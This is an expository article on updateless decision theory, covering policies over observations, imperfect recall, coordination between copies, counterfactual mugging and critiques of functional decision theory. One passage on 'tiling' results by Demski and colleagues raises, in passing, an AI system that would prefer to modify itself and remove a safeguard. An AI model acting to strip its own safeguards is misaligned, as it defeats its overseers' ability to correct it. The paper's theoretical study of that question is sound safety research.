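# Observation-dependent policies and randomisation in updateless decision theory

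## Policies, observations and decision points that look alike

In decision theory, a policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. "Stop on red, go on green" is a policy. Two drivers who approach a crossing from different roads can both follow it and still act differently, because one sees red and the other sees green. Now suppose the signals fail and both drivers see a dark lamp, with nothing else to tell their situations apart. The policy needs another clause for dark lamps. If that clause names a single action, either both drivers will wait or both will drive into the crossing. If it tells each driver to toss their own coin to decide, sometimes one will go while the other waits.

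In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, an agent chooses a policy. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the best policy is the mapping from observations to actions that does best as judged by the agent's prior beliefs.

An observation here means any input the agent can condition its action on, such as a colour, a name tag, a message or the result of a coin toss. With two observations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. In the case of the lights, the agent can obey the signal, do the reverse, always stop or always go. A policy may also assign probabilities to actions. Each run of the agent's decision procedure is an instance, and instances that run the same procedure are copies. Copies may receive the same observation or different ones.

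### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Expected utility is the standard measure of how good a choice is, whether of an act or a whole policy. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his probability of passing. Suppose a pass has a utility of 10 and a fail 0, and studying reduces utility by 2 but raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 90%. Then his expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 if he studies and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if he doesn't.

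So the calculation requires the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and philosophers disagree about how to read that "if". Their usual test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

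Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so under EDT the agent should take one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone, so under CDT the agent should take both.

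EDT and CDT also disagree when two agents think alike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two isolated people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the two are psychological twins and know it, one twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but doesn't cause the other to cooperate. EDT therefore favours cooperating, while CDT favours defecting.

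One can also ask which policy the agent would have wanted before the problem began. A policy's ex ante value is its expected utility calculated before any observation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate it for a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. This calculation lets the prediction vary with the policy, as an evidential theorist would, but a causal theorist need not accept it in every version of the problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, then under CDT any later moment is too late to influence the prediction, and taking both boxes is still better.

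### Decision trees and information sets

Problems with several steps are easier to handle as trees. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the standard definition. The tree starts at a root and branches, with an action on each branch. At some nodes the agent chooses, at others chance does so with fixed probabilities, and every path ends at a leaf, which carries a utility. The ex ante value of a policy x is then

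U(x) = Σ P(z | x) · u(z),

where the sum runs over the leaves z, u(z) is the utility at a leaf, and P(z | x) is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to that leaf.

A decision tree represents what the agent observes by grouping its decision points into information sets. The agent cannot tell the points in an information set apart when it acts. They must all offer the same actions, since the agent could otherwise distinguish them by the actions available, and a policy has to treat them all alike. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state as a basic assumption that the decision-maker cannot plan to assign different actions to two points in the same information set. Each observation therefore corresponds to one information set and one entry in the policy.

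In a simple decision tree, chance tosses a fair coin and the agent then bets on heads or tails, with utility 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent sees the coin before betting, its two decision points lie in separate information sets, so the policy "bet on what you see" is available and has an ex ante value of 1. If the agent doesn't see the coin, both points lie in one information set, so a policy prescribes the same action, or the same randomisation, at both. Every policy, including those that randomise, then has an ex ante value of 1/2.

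### Forgetting what one did, and whether one did it

The agent with the covered coin lacks information but has not lost any. Under imperfect recall, the agent has lost information, in that its information set does not reveal everything it earlier knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein define this precisely using the agent's *experience* at each decision point, which is the sequence of information sets it has passed through, including the current one, and the actions it has taken along the way. Recall is perfect if any two decision points in the same information set have the same experience, and imperfect otherwise.

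Suppose someone puts a key in the left or right drawer and a week later, having forgotten which, opens one of the two. The tree has a first decision point with two branches, each leading to another decision point. These two later points share an information set even though different earlier choices lead to them, so recall is imperfect. This need not do any harm, because anyone who adopts the policy "always use the left drawer" finds the key every time.

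Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall in which the agent can reach one information set more than once in a single run. Suppose a patient should take exactly one pill a day. A nurse offers the pill twice, and the patient cannot tell whether a given offer is the first or the second. The patient takes or declines the pill at the root, each choice leads to another decision point with the same two options, and all three points belong to one information set. The utility is 1 if the patient ends up with one pill and 0 otherwise. A pill box with dated compartments would solve the problem, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent cannot use an external device to keep track of information it would otherwise lose. Their own example is a driver who cannot tell which of two motorway exits he has reached.

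*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) usefully distinguishes the two cases. A forgetful agent has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, but it still has a separate rule for each decision. An absentminded agent cannot tell whether it has already decided, so it must use a single rule on both occasions. The owner of the key is forgetful and can plan separately where to put it and where to look, while the patient is absentminded and can plan only how to respond to an offer.

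### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure strategy is a policy that uses no randomness. With a mixed strategy, the agent makes one random draw at the start, which selects a pure strategy for the whole run. A behavioural strategy assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set, and the agent makes an independent draw every time it reaches that set.

The kind of randomness the agent has matters a good deal. Suppose the owner of the key also wants to keep a thief guessing. With a mixed strategy, one toss selects either "left both times" or "right both times", so the thief faces even odds and the owner always finds the key. With a behavioural strategy that tosses a fair coin at each step, the thief faces the same odds, but the owner opens the wrong drawer half the time. The mixed strategy has a drawback, which the diagrams of Fox and colleagues make explicit. Every later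 decision needs the result of the first toss, so an owner who has forgotten the drawer must still have that result. This can change the problem by adding a link between decisions that the original lacked.

The patient, by contrast, does better by randomising separately at each offer than by using a mixed strategy. The pure strategy "take it" leads to two pills and "decline it" leads to none. Both are worth 0, so a mixed strategy, which selects one of them, is also worth 0. Suppose instead that the patient takes the pill with probability p at each offer, with a fresh draw each time. The chance of taking only the first pill is p(1 − p), and the chance of taking only the second is (1 − p)p. The ex ante value is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2.

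### Two copies as one player

The patient's tree also fits a problem in which nobody forgets anything. In a comment on *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014), Scott Garrabrant imagined two copies of an agent in identical situations, each choosing A or B. They win if they choose differently and lose if they choose the same. If A stands for "take" and B for "decline", the leaves match the patient's exactly. The copies always lose if one draw settles both choices, but they can win half the time if each draws independently.

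To turn such a case into a tree, cousin_it's post puts the different agents' decision points in sequence and groups them into information sets, as though one player faced them all. Putting simultaneous acts in sequence doesn't change the calculation. Suppose the policy takes action a on observation o with probability π(a | o). Both copies apply the same policy to the same observation and draw independently, so the probability that the first does a and the second does b is π(a | o) · π(b | o). For a single player who passes through the information set twice, multiplying along the path gives the same probability of a on the first pass and b on the second. If the utilities at the leaves are also the same, every policy has the same ex ante value in both problems. The order of the copies in the tree gives neither of them any information, since neither sees the other's choice, just as the absentminded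 player doesn't remember making one.

This works because the copies share one utility function. The idea dates back at least to 1957, when, as Piccione and Rubinstein recount, Isbell interpreted the single decision-maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests, who act at different times on instructions from the centre. Such an organisation can show imperfect recall because its agents cannot communicate or because it has to keep their instructions short. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the same reading to software that runs in many places at once. Their example is a recommendation system installed on many phones, each out of contact with the operator for a day. Under a pure strategy, every phone shows the same content, so the operator learns very little about what users like. If each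 phone makes its own random draw, the operator can learn more by treating the results as an experiment.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, go further and find no sharp distinction between being absentminded, being several copies of one agent, and being separate agents in symmetric positions who play alike. The requirement to play alike is essential, because two ordinary teammates could agree beforehand that one plays A and the other B, and they would win Garrabrant's game every time. When Tewolde and colleagues translate a case of absentmindedness into a two-player team game, they therefore assign the roles secretly at random and require both players to use the same probabilities. If either condition is dropped in their worked case, the team does better than the absentminded agent could.

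Whether copies can draw independently depends on how they are built and where they are. Garrabrant called it an empirical question. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input and no outside source of randomness will produce the same output, so they lose the A-or-B game.

Suppose instead that one copy finds a card marked 1 and the other a card marked 2. The policy "A on 1, B on 2" then wins every time, without randomness or communication. Without the cards, the copies can win at most half the time, and only if each tosses its own coin. A fixed policy can assign different actions to instances that observe different things, but instances that observe the same thing can act differently only if they randomise independently.

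## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

A copy must work out the policy "A on 1, B on 2" on its own, after seeing the number on its card. In the first version of updateless decision theory, UDT1.0, the agent looks for the best action given that number, which can lose the game. In the second version, UDT1.1, the agent first finds the best policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to its number.

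### Where the theory came from

In 2009 LessWrong contributors were discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which was still largely unpublished. Dai saw little hope that a full account would appear soon, so *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) combined ideas from the forum with a few new ones into an alternative. A central idea came from Vladimir Nesov, who had argued for months that an agent should maximise the expected utility of its whole strategy rather than of each decision separately. Nesov had also devised counterfactual mugging, a problem in which an agent must decide whether to pay after losing a coin toss, when only an agent that would pay could have gained by winning. Dai credited Nesov with the updateless solution to that problem and claimed only to have restated it so that it was easier to understand.

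Dai considers the decision from the point of view of a program S, which receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on X, any larger program that calls S on X will receive Y and run accordingly. So will any program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine, since that must also return Y on X. Dai treats the universe as a program in which S runs at one or more places. By choosing its output on X, S therefore chooses what happens at every place where it receives X, including in copies of the agent and in a predictor's simulations of it.

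S usually can't work out all these consequences with certainty. Dai therefore gave it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might run, given each possible output. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai left open how the subroutine should assign the probabilities.

### The three rules

Formulas make it easier to compare this with evidential decision theory. Let o be the agent's observation, a an action and U the utility, and let E be the expectation under the agent's prior beliefs. Let π* be the agent's own policy, which it doesn't yet know because it is still working out what to do. Under EDT, the agent takes the action a that maximises

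E(U | O = o, π*(o) = a).

In words, it supposes that it has observed o and responds with a, and averages over the possibilities that remain. LessWrong's wiki describes UDT1.0 as the same rule with the observation dropped. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the quantity to maximise as

E(U | π*(o) = a).

The symbol o is still there, because the agent has to know which entry in its policy it is filling in. But it no longer supposes that o has happened, so possibilities in which it observes something else keep their prior weight. Under UDT1.1, the agent compares whole policies. It finds the policy π that maximises

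E(U | π* = π)

and then takes the action π(o).

Choosing without updating on the observation often leads to the same choice as updating on it. Suppose the agent bets on a coin it can see, and the coin shows heads. Under EDT, a bet on heads is worth 1 and a bet on tails 0. Under UDT1.0, tails still has probability 1/2, and in that case the agent doesn't use its response to heads. If the agent expects a utility of c when the coin lands tails, the two bets are worth 1/2 + c/2 and c/2. Betting on heads is therefore better under both rules, whatever c is.

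Dai gives a longer example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answer. The agent's input is the list of balls drawn so far. The answers that score best on average are the proportions of red among the remaining balls, such as 3/8 after two reds. Ordinary updating would give the same answers, although the agent never revises its prior. More generally, Demski and colleagues state that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation o when its response to o has a negligible effect on the probabilities of other observations and on the utility it can expect after them.

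McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates both versions in terms of Dai's programs. A history h is a complete record of how the world runs. In UDT1.0 the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, h), the probability that h results if the agent returns Y on input X, and the agent returns the Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, h) · U(h),

where the sum runs over all histories. In UDT1.1 the intuition takes a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs, and the agent looks for the f that maximises Σ M(f, h) · U(h). No input appears in this second sum. The agent can therefore do the calculation once, remember the winning mapping, and simply look up its output whenever an input arrives.

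### Two numbered copies

Dai at first assumed that UDT1.0 would produce the best policy without anyone having to specify it, because logical links between the instances would coordinate their choices. In February 2010 Dai found an apparent counterexample. Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a very powerful and reliable being, tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. The copies then play the A-or-B game without communicating, and each wins $10 if they choose differently.

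The copy that sees a 1 has to work out what choosing A on input 1 would imply about the same program's output on input 2. Suppose it implies that the program also outputs A on input 2. By symmetry, choosing B on input 1 implies B on input 2. The copies then make the same choice whether they pick A or B, so they get nothing.

Suppose instead that choosing A on seeing a 1 implies choosing B on seeing a 2, and by symmetry that choosing B on a 1 implies choosing A on a 2. Now both options appear to be worth $10, so the copy that sees a 1 might as well take A. But the copy that sees a 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. They get nothing again, although each expected $10.

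Being unsure what the other copy will choose doesn't help. If each copy thinks the other has a 50% chance of choosing A, regardless of its own choice, then both options are again tied, with an expected value of $5. Two copies that break ties alphabetically will both choose A.

Under UDT1.1, each copy puts its number aside and goes through the four possible mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
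|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, but the tie is now harmless. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same row. If that row is "A on 1, B on 2", each copy looks up its number, and the first chooses A and the second chooses B.

UDT1.1 can also consider policies that randomise, but here they do no better than the best deterministic policies. If the copies independently choose A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their choices differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. This equals 1 only when one of p₁ and p₂ is 1 and the other is 0, which gives the two winning rows of the table.

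### Stuck at $10 with $20 on offer

UDT1.0 can also go wrong when instances need to choose alike, rather than differently as the numbered copies do. LessWrong's wiki gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The obvious policy is to take $20 however the coin lands.

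Whether a UDT1.0 agent takes the $20 depends on its prior. Suppose the coin shows heads, and the agent thinks it would take $10 on tails with probability q, regardless of what it does on heads. Taking $10 is then worth 10q, and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so taking $10 is worth more if q is above 2/3. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent that starts out expecting to take $10 takes it whichever way the coin lands. An agent that was certain its two answers would match would take $20, but UDT1.0 doesn't require that belief. A UDT1.1 agent compares "always $10" directly with "always $20" and chooses the second.

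Demski and colleagues describe a version that uses amnesia instead of a simulation. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. A UDT1.0 agent that expects its other instance to press red will press red too.

They add that if the two occasions looked identical, the agent would press green every time. With a single observation, supposing "I press green on seeing this" means supposing that both instances press green, so UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 give the same answer. If the agent is told which occasion it is, its policy has two entries instead of one, and under UDT1.0 it chooses each entry while guessing at the other. The extra observation does no harm under UDT1.1, because the agent can still choose a policy that ignores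 it.

### Instances as players with one payoff

These failures are familiar from game theory. Suppose a separate player chooses the agent's action for each observation, and all the players receive the same payoff. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the coin case, "always $20" is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to $10 would reduce the payoff from $20 to nothing. "Always $10" is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. Both players would have to switch together to get from "always $10" to "always $20", so examining one choice at a time will not find this improvement.

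So each action can be a best response to the others without the policy being the best available. But if the policy is the best available, no change to a single action improves it, because changing an action gives another policy, and no policy does better.

cousin_it (2018), in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, builds on this second point. In any game where all the players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is an equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility possible. A commenter replied that agents who each decide alone on the basis of an equilibrium may settle in a poor one, as in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both will hunt hares. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*,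 accordingly describes UDT1.1 as ensuring that an agent can "hunt stag with itself".

cousin_it doesn't think that the purpose of UDT1.1 is to select among equilibria, and gives two games to show why. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. In the first game, they each win $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. There are two equilibria, yet UDT1.0 is enough: Alice and Bob have the same observation, so an agent can prove that if every instance with this observation presses 2, the payoff is $200.

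In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both players to obey whatever they are told, but an agent told to press 1 cannot easily prove how much it would win by obeying, because that depends on what the other player does, and the other player may have received a different instruction. On this view, UDT1.1 lets the agent reach more equilibria.

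The commenter objected that the second game is easy for an agent that works with probabilities. Obeying earns $500 instead of $100 if the other player obeys, and $100 instead of nothing if the other player doesn't, so it is better unless the agent thinks its own obedience makes the other's less likely. cousin_it agreed that the distinction between the two theories may become less clear once agents rely on probabilities instead of proofs. The coin case is the more serious problem for such agents, because the poor policy persists there even when the agent predicts itself perfectly.

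### Whether UDT1.0 really fails

Some readers rejected Dai's argument about the numbered copies because it relies on symmetry twice. The inputs "1" and "2" are different, and "A on 1, B on 2" is a more natural pairing than the reverse. Mitchell Porter described solving the problem this way, by noticing that A is the first letter and B the second, and trusting the copy to notice it too.

Dai replied that the question was whether an agent can find the right answer just by considering what its choice implies about its other instances, using a method that also works for other problems. Porter's solution adds a convention for matching numbers to letters. The objection does show that a UDT1.0 agent with suitably lopsided expectations can win, but the win then comes from those expectations. It also wouldn't defend UDT1.0 in general, since the coin case doesn't depend on symmetry.

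Tyrrell McAllister made the objection more precise by constructing a mathematical intuition that works. On input 1, the agent is certain that the other copy chooses B, whatever the agent itself chooses. On input 2, it is certain that the other copy chooses A. UDT1.0 then returns A on 1 and B on 2, and both copies get their $10. McAllister concluded that an agent does not need UDT1.1 to win this game.

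Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then written an intuition to match. By the same method, one could "prove" that UDT1.0 selects any action, including the worst. Nesov argued that the theory lacks a general account of how the intuition gets its probabilities from a description of the world.

McAllister answered with three conditions that don't mention which outcome wins:

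- The intuition must be certain about what follows from each output.
- The agent must actually receive the utility it expects.
- If someone altered the agent's output on one input only, what then happened must be what the intuition had predicted for that output.

Checking every case, McAllister found that all the intuitions that satisfy these conditions win the game.

This improves on the first answer, but its success depends on the game. The three conditions in effect require the agent's outputs to form an equilibrium. With the numbered copies, every equilibrium without randomness wins, because two copies that matched would gain if either switched. In the coin case, an agent that always takes $10, and is certain that its other instance does the same, also satisfies all three conditions. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would be enough in general. Nesov also questioned the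 demand for certainty. Two intuitions pass the test, one for each winning mapping, and nothing in the problem favours either, so it is hard to see how an agent could infer which is correct. McAllister replied that whoever builds the agent could choose between them alphabetically.

### Breaking ties between different agents

UDT1.1 also needs an order of this kind, because two mappings tie for best. Copies that ran the same search but broke the tie differently could both choose A. UDT1.0 would fail even without a tie. cousin_it points out that if both copies preferred "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse, there would be a single best policy, but a UDT1.0 agent still couldn't prove what would result from choosing A on 1.

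Dai offered UDT1.1 as a solution only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. McAllister asked what happens when the code differs. Suppose Omega labels one agent with a spade and the other with a club. Each can adopt the rule "whoever has the first label takes A", but neither knows which suit the other puts first. One reader said that spades conventionally come before clubs, as in bridge and poker, while another would have used alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. If the two agents' orders are unrelated, they will coordinate only half the time, no better than if each had flipped a private coin.

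One commenter answered that such agents can't coordinate unless they can communicate, for instance by talking or by reading each other's source code, and that coordination is easy if they can. Others suggested choosing whatever order seems most obvious to everyone, which will work to the extent that the agents share a culture. A distinguishing label therefore helps only agents that already have a common way of interpreting it, as copies automatically do.

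Demski extends the point from tie-breaking to beliefs. UDT1.1 lets an agent coordinate with itself because all its instances evaluate policies from the same prior, which is a reasonable assumption about a single agent. Different agents have no particular reason to share a prior, even if each sets aside everything it has observed to reason from a neutral starting point.

### Would the agent want to change its own rule?

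An agent that can foresee its decision theory sometimes failing has a reason to replace that theory. Demski and colleagues examine when this happens. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their interest comes from AI safety, where a safeguard is of little use if the system would prefer to remove it, but the results apply to agents in general.

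In this model, an observation includes whatever the agent remembers, and a policy-point is a pair of one observation and one action. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to contain certain other policy-points. Every policy that uses such actions has an "effective" counterpart, under which the agent behaves identically from the outside but only pretends to modify itself.

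The first theorem shows that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on a policy's effective behaviour. A fair world may penalise agents for walking east, since they can walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. The theorem holds because a self-modifying policy and its effective counterpart have the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every action in advance, so no instance has to trust another.

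UDT1.0 chooses one policy-point at a time, so trust matters. To exclude the traps, the second theorem adds an assumption about coordination: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when judged individually. This fails for an agent stuck at $10, because "always $20" is the better policy but $20 on heads looks worse than $10. Under the assumption, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper acknowledges that this assumes most of what it was supposed to explain, and calls the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

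The third theorem has the same conclusion, but its premises concern the agent's reasoning. The agent knows that UDT1.0 will select its response to any other observation, but not which action it will select. Each self-modification can force only one policy-point, and has the same value as an outwardly identical action combined with the forced response, so the most it can do is secure the ideal response to the other observation. The agent gains nothing by forcing that response if it already expects its other instance to give it.

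The argument depends mainly on two premises. The first, again a form of coordination, requires the response that looks best on its own to belong to the best pair of responses as well. This premise also fails in the $10 trap. The second, which the paper calls "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to value its other instance's choice at least as highly as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement by letting the agent undervalue that choice, provided that the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

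## Whether to keep to the policy after observing

Copies that settle on "A on 1, B on 2" have no reason to regret it once they see their numbers. A copy that sees a 1 and expects the other to keep to the policy wins $10 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. But sometimes the best policy includes an action that, once the agent has to take it, can only make the agent worse off.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

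The policy needs just one entry, for what to do when Omega asks. Before the toss, paying is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45,

and refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $10 and brings nothing in return.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the post that introduced the problem, sets the stakes at $100 and $10,000, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Nesov also removed the usual reasons for paying. Omega never comes back, so the agent can't earn a reputation. The agent had no warning, so it couldn't have signed a contract that fined it for refusing. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the coin lands tails in almost all the worlds and hardly anyone collects the $10,000.

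According to LessWrong's wiki, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, while UDT agents pay. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't cause a gain, and an EDT agent refuses because paying isn't evidence of a gain once the agent knows that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent pays because it still gives heads a probability of 1/2.

### Coordination and excluded possibilities

An agent can have two different reasons to choose a whole policy. It may want to coordinate its instances, and it may still care about possibilities that its observation has ruled out.

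The numbered copies need only to coordinate. Both of them exist, and a copy that sees a 1 learns which of the two it is without ruling out anything that either could win. The mugging needs no coordination, since the policy has a single entry, and UDT1.0, which can fail with the numbered copies, is enough to secure the $45. But the agent must still care about heads after seeing tails. A person could therefore work out a joint plan with a copy and then refuse to pay Omega without being inconsistent.

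The instances in the mugging can be treated as players with one payoff only if each cares about both ways the coin could land. If each cares only about its own case, the player on tails loses $10 by paying, while the player on heads gains $100 if the other pays. Their interests then conflict, and coordination gives the player on tails no reason to pay.

A symmetrical version of the problem seems to make a stronger case for paying, but paying in the original mugging still needs a separate argument. In the symmetrical version, Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then hands over $100 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Agents who pay end up with $90 for certain, and agents who refuse end up with nothing. Because the reward now arrives in the actual world, an agent that has seen tails and no longer cares about heads can still pay, if it takes its own choice as evidence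 of what it would have done on heads. This is the same reasoning that supports coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins.

### The earlier point of view

One such argument appeared in the replies to Nesov's post. If Omega told you that the coin had landed heads, but that you would get nothing because you would have refused to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. So before the toss you should want to be that sort of person, and that requires actually paying if the coin lands tails.

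Another reader answered that the even odds no longer exist, because the coin has landed and handing over the money won't win the larger sum. Both readers have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the calculation made before the toss should still guide the choice after it.

A third reader offered a more familiar example in support of paying Omega. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Two people replied that they would pay him back, one noting that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and that you may want him to do the same again. Nesov excluded both motives. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling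 to repay him. The intuition that you should repay Bob therefore only weakly supports paying Omega.

### Binding and resolve

The conflict between a good plan and the steps it requires also arises without predictors. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) takes an example from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with a utility of −9.

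If Eve could bind herself irrevocably to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the ability to bind oneself can be very useful, but that lacking it isn't a failure of rationality. Some situations leave rational agents worse off because they can't bind themselves. This is also a good defence for someone who refuses to pay Omega, who can say that they would have bound themselves to pay if they could, and that it was bad luck that they couldn't.

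Meacham rejects this defence. An agent who can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem is no excuse for doing badly in this one. The excuse would work if every decision rule led to disaster without binding. Meacham therefore constructs a rule that doesn't. Under "cohesive decision theory", an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. It finds the strategy S with the highest value of

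Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is its initial utility. A strategy covers every decision problem the agent might face. Apart from Dai's programs, this is very close to UDT1.1, and it comes in a causal and an evidential form.

Meacham also describes a case, due to Arntzenius, in which an agent loses money over time by abandoning a policy. The Yankees play the Red Sox in ten baseball games and have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

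Betting on the Yankees regardless is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. If an EDT agent hears from the predictor that it will win its bet, it bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If it hears that it will lose, it again bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Over the series it can expect to lose $7, whereas it could have expected to gain $7 by ignoring the predictor, as a CDT agent does. This case supports keeping to a policy better than the mugging does, because the agent itself loses money over the series.

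Edward McClennen and David Gauthier offered a different answer to the problem of binding. In McClennen's term, a resolute agent carries out a good plan because it has adopted it, even when a particular step has become unattractive, and needs no external constraint such as a contract or a locked door. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, makes the related point that past decisions in general have rational authority, and that an agent who carries one out is still in control rather than being controlled by a mechanism.

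Under resolute choice, Eve should stop after a hundred pieces if she has resolved to. Meacham notes that his own rule is weaker, since it permits her to stop without requiring it. But resolute choice depends on an earlier plan, and Nesov's agent never had one. If Omega had explained the game before tossing the coin, a resolute agent could have decided to pay and then paid. Cohesive decision theory doesn't require a plan, willpower or foresight, so it also applies to the surprise version.

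Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to cover surprises with a very general plan, which is to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied presents this as cooperation with one's past self, separate from the question of which choice is rational, and expects sceptics to find it easier to accept. This gives someone a reason to pay if they made the commitment before the coin was tossed, but not if they never made it, because then they have no committed past self to cooperate with.

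### Blackmail

Philosophers' published criticisms mostly concern functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) is an edited version of a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

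In Schwarz's main example, someone has a secret that would ruin them and can keep it safe with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. A victim who follows FDT refuses, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane because the blackmailer has already made the demand, so the victim can no longer avoid receiving it.

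Defenders reply that FDT agents do better overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people are compared. Refusers face fewer demands, so they may well do better across a whole population, but among people who have received a demand, those who pay do far better. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should be judged by how its followers do in each problem, however they got into it, but admits that he can't prove this is the right test. One reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser. Schwarz replied that his predictors are fallible, so they occasionally do.

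Success across a population isn't a reliable argument for the updateless side either. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists a counterexample. In a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, the CDT agents do better when random pairs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

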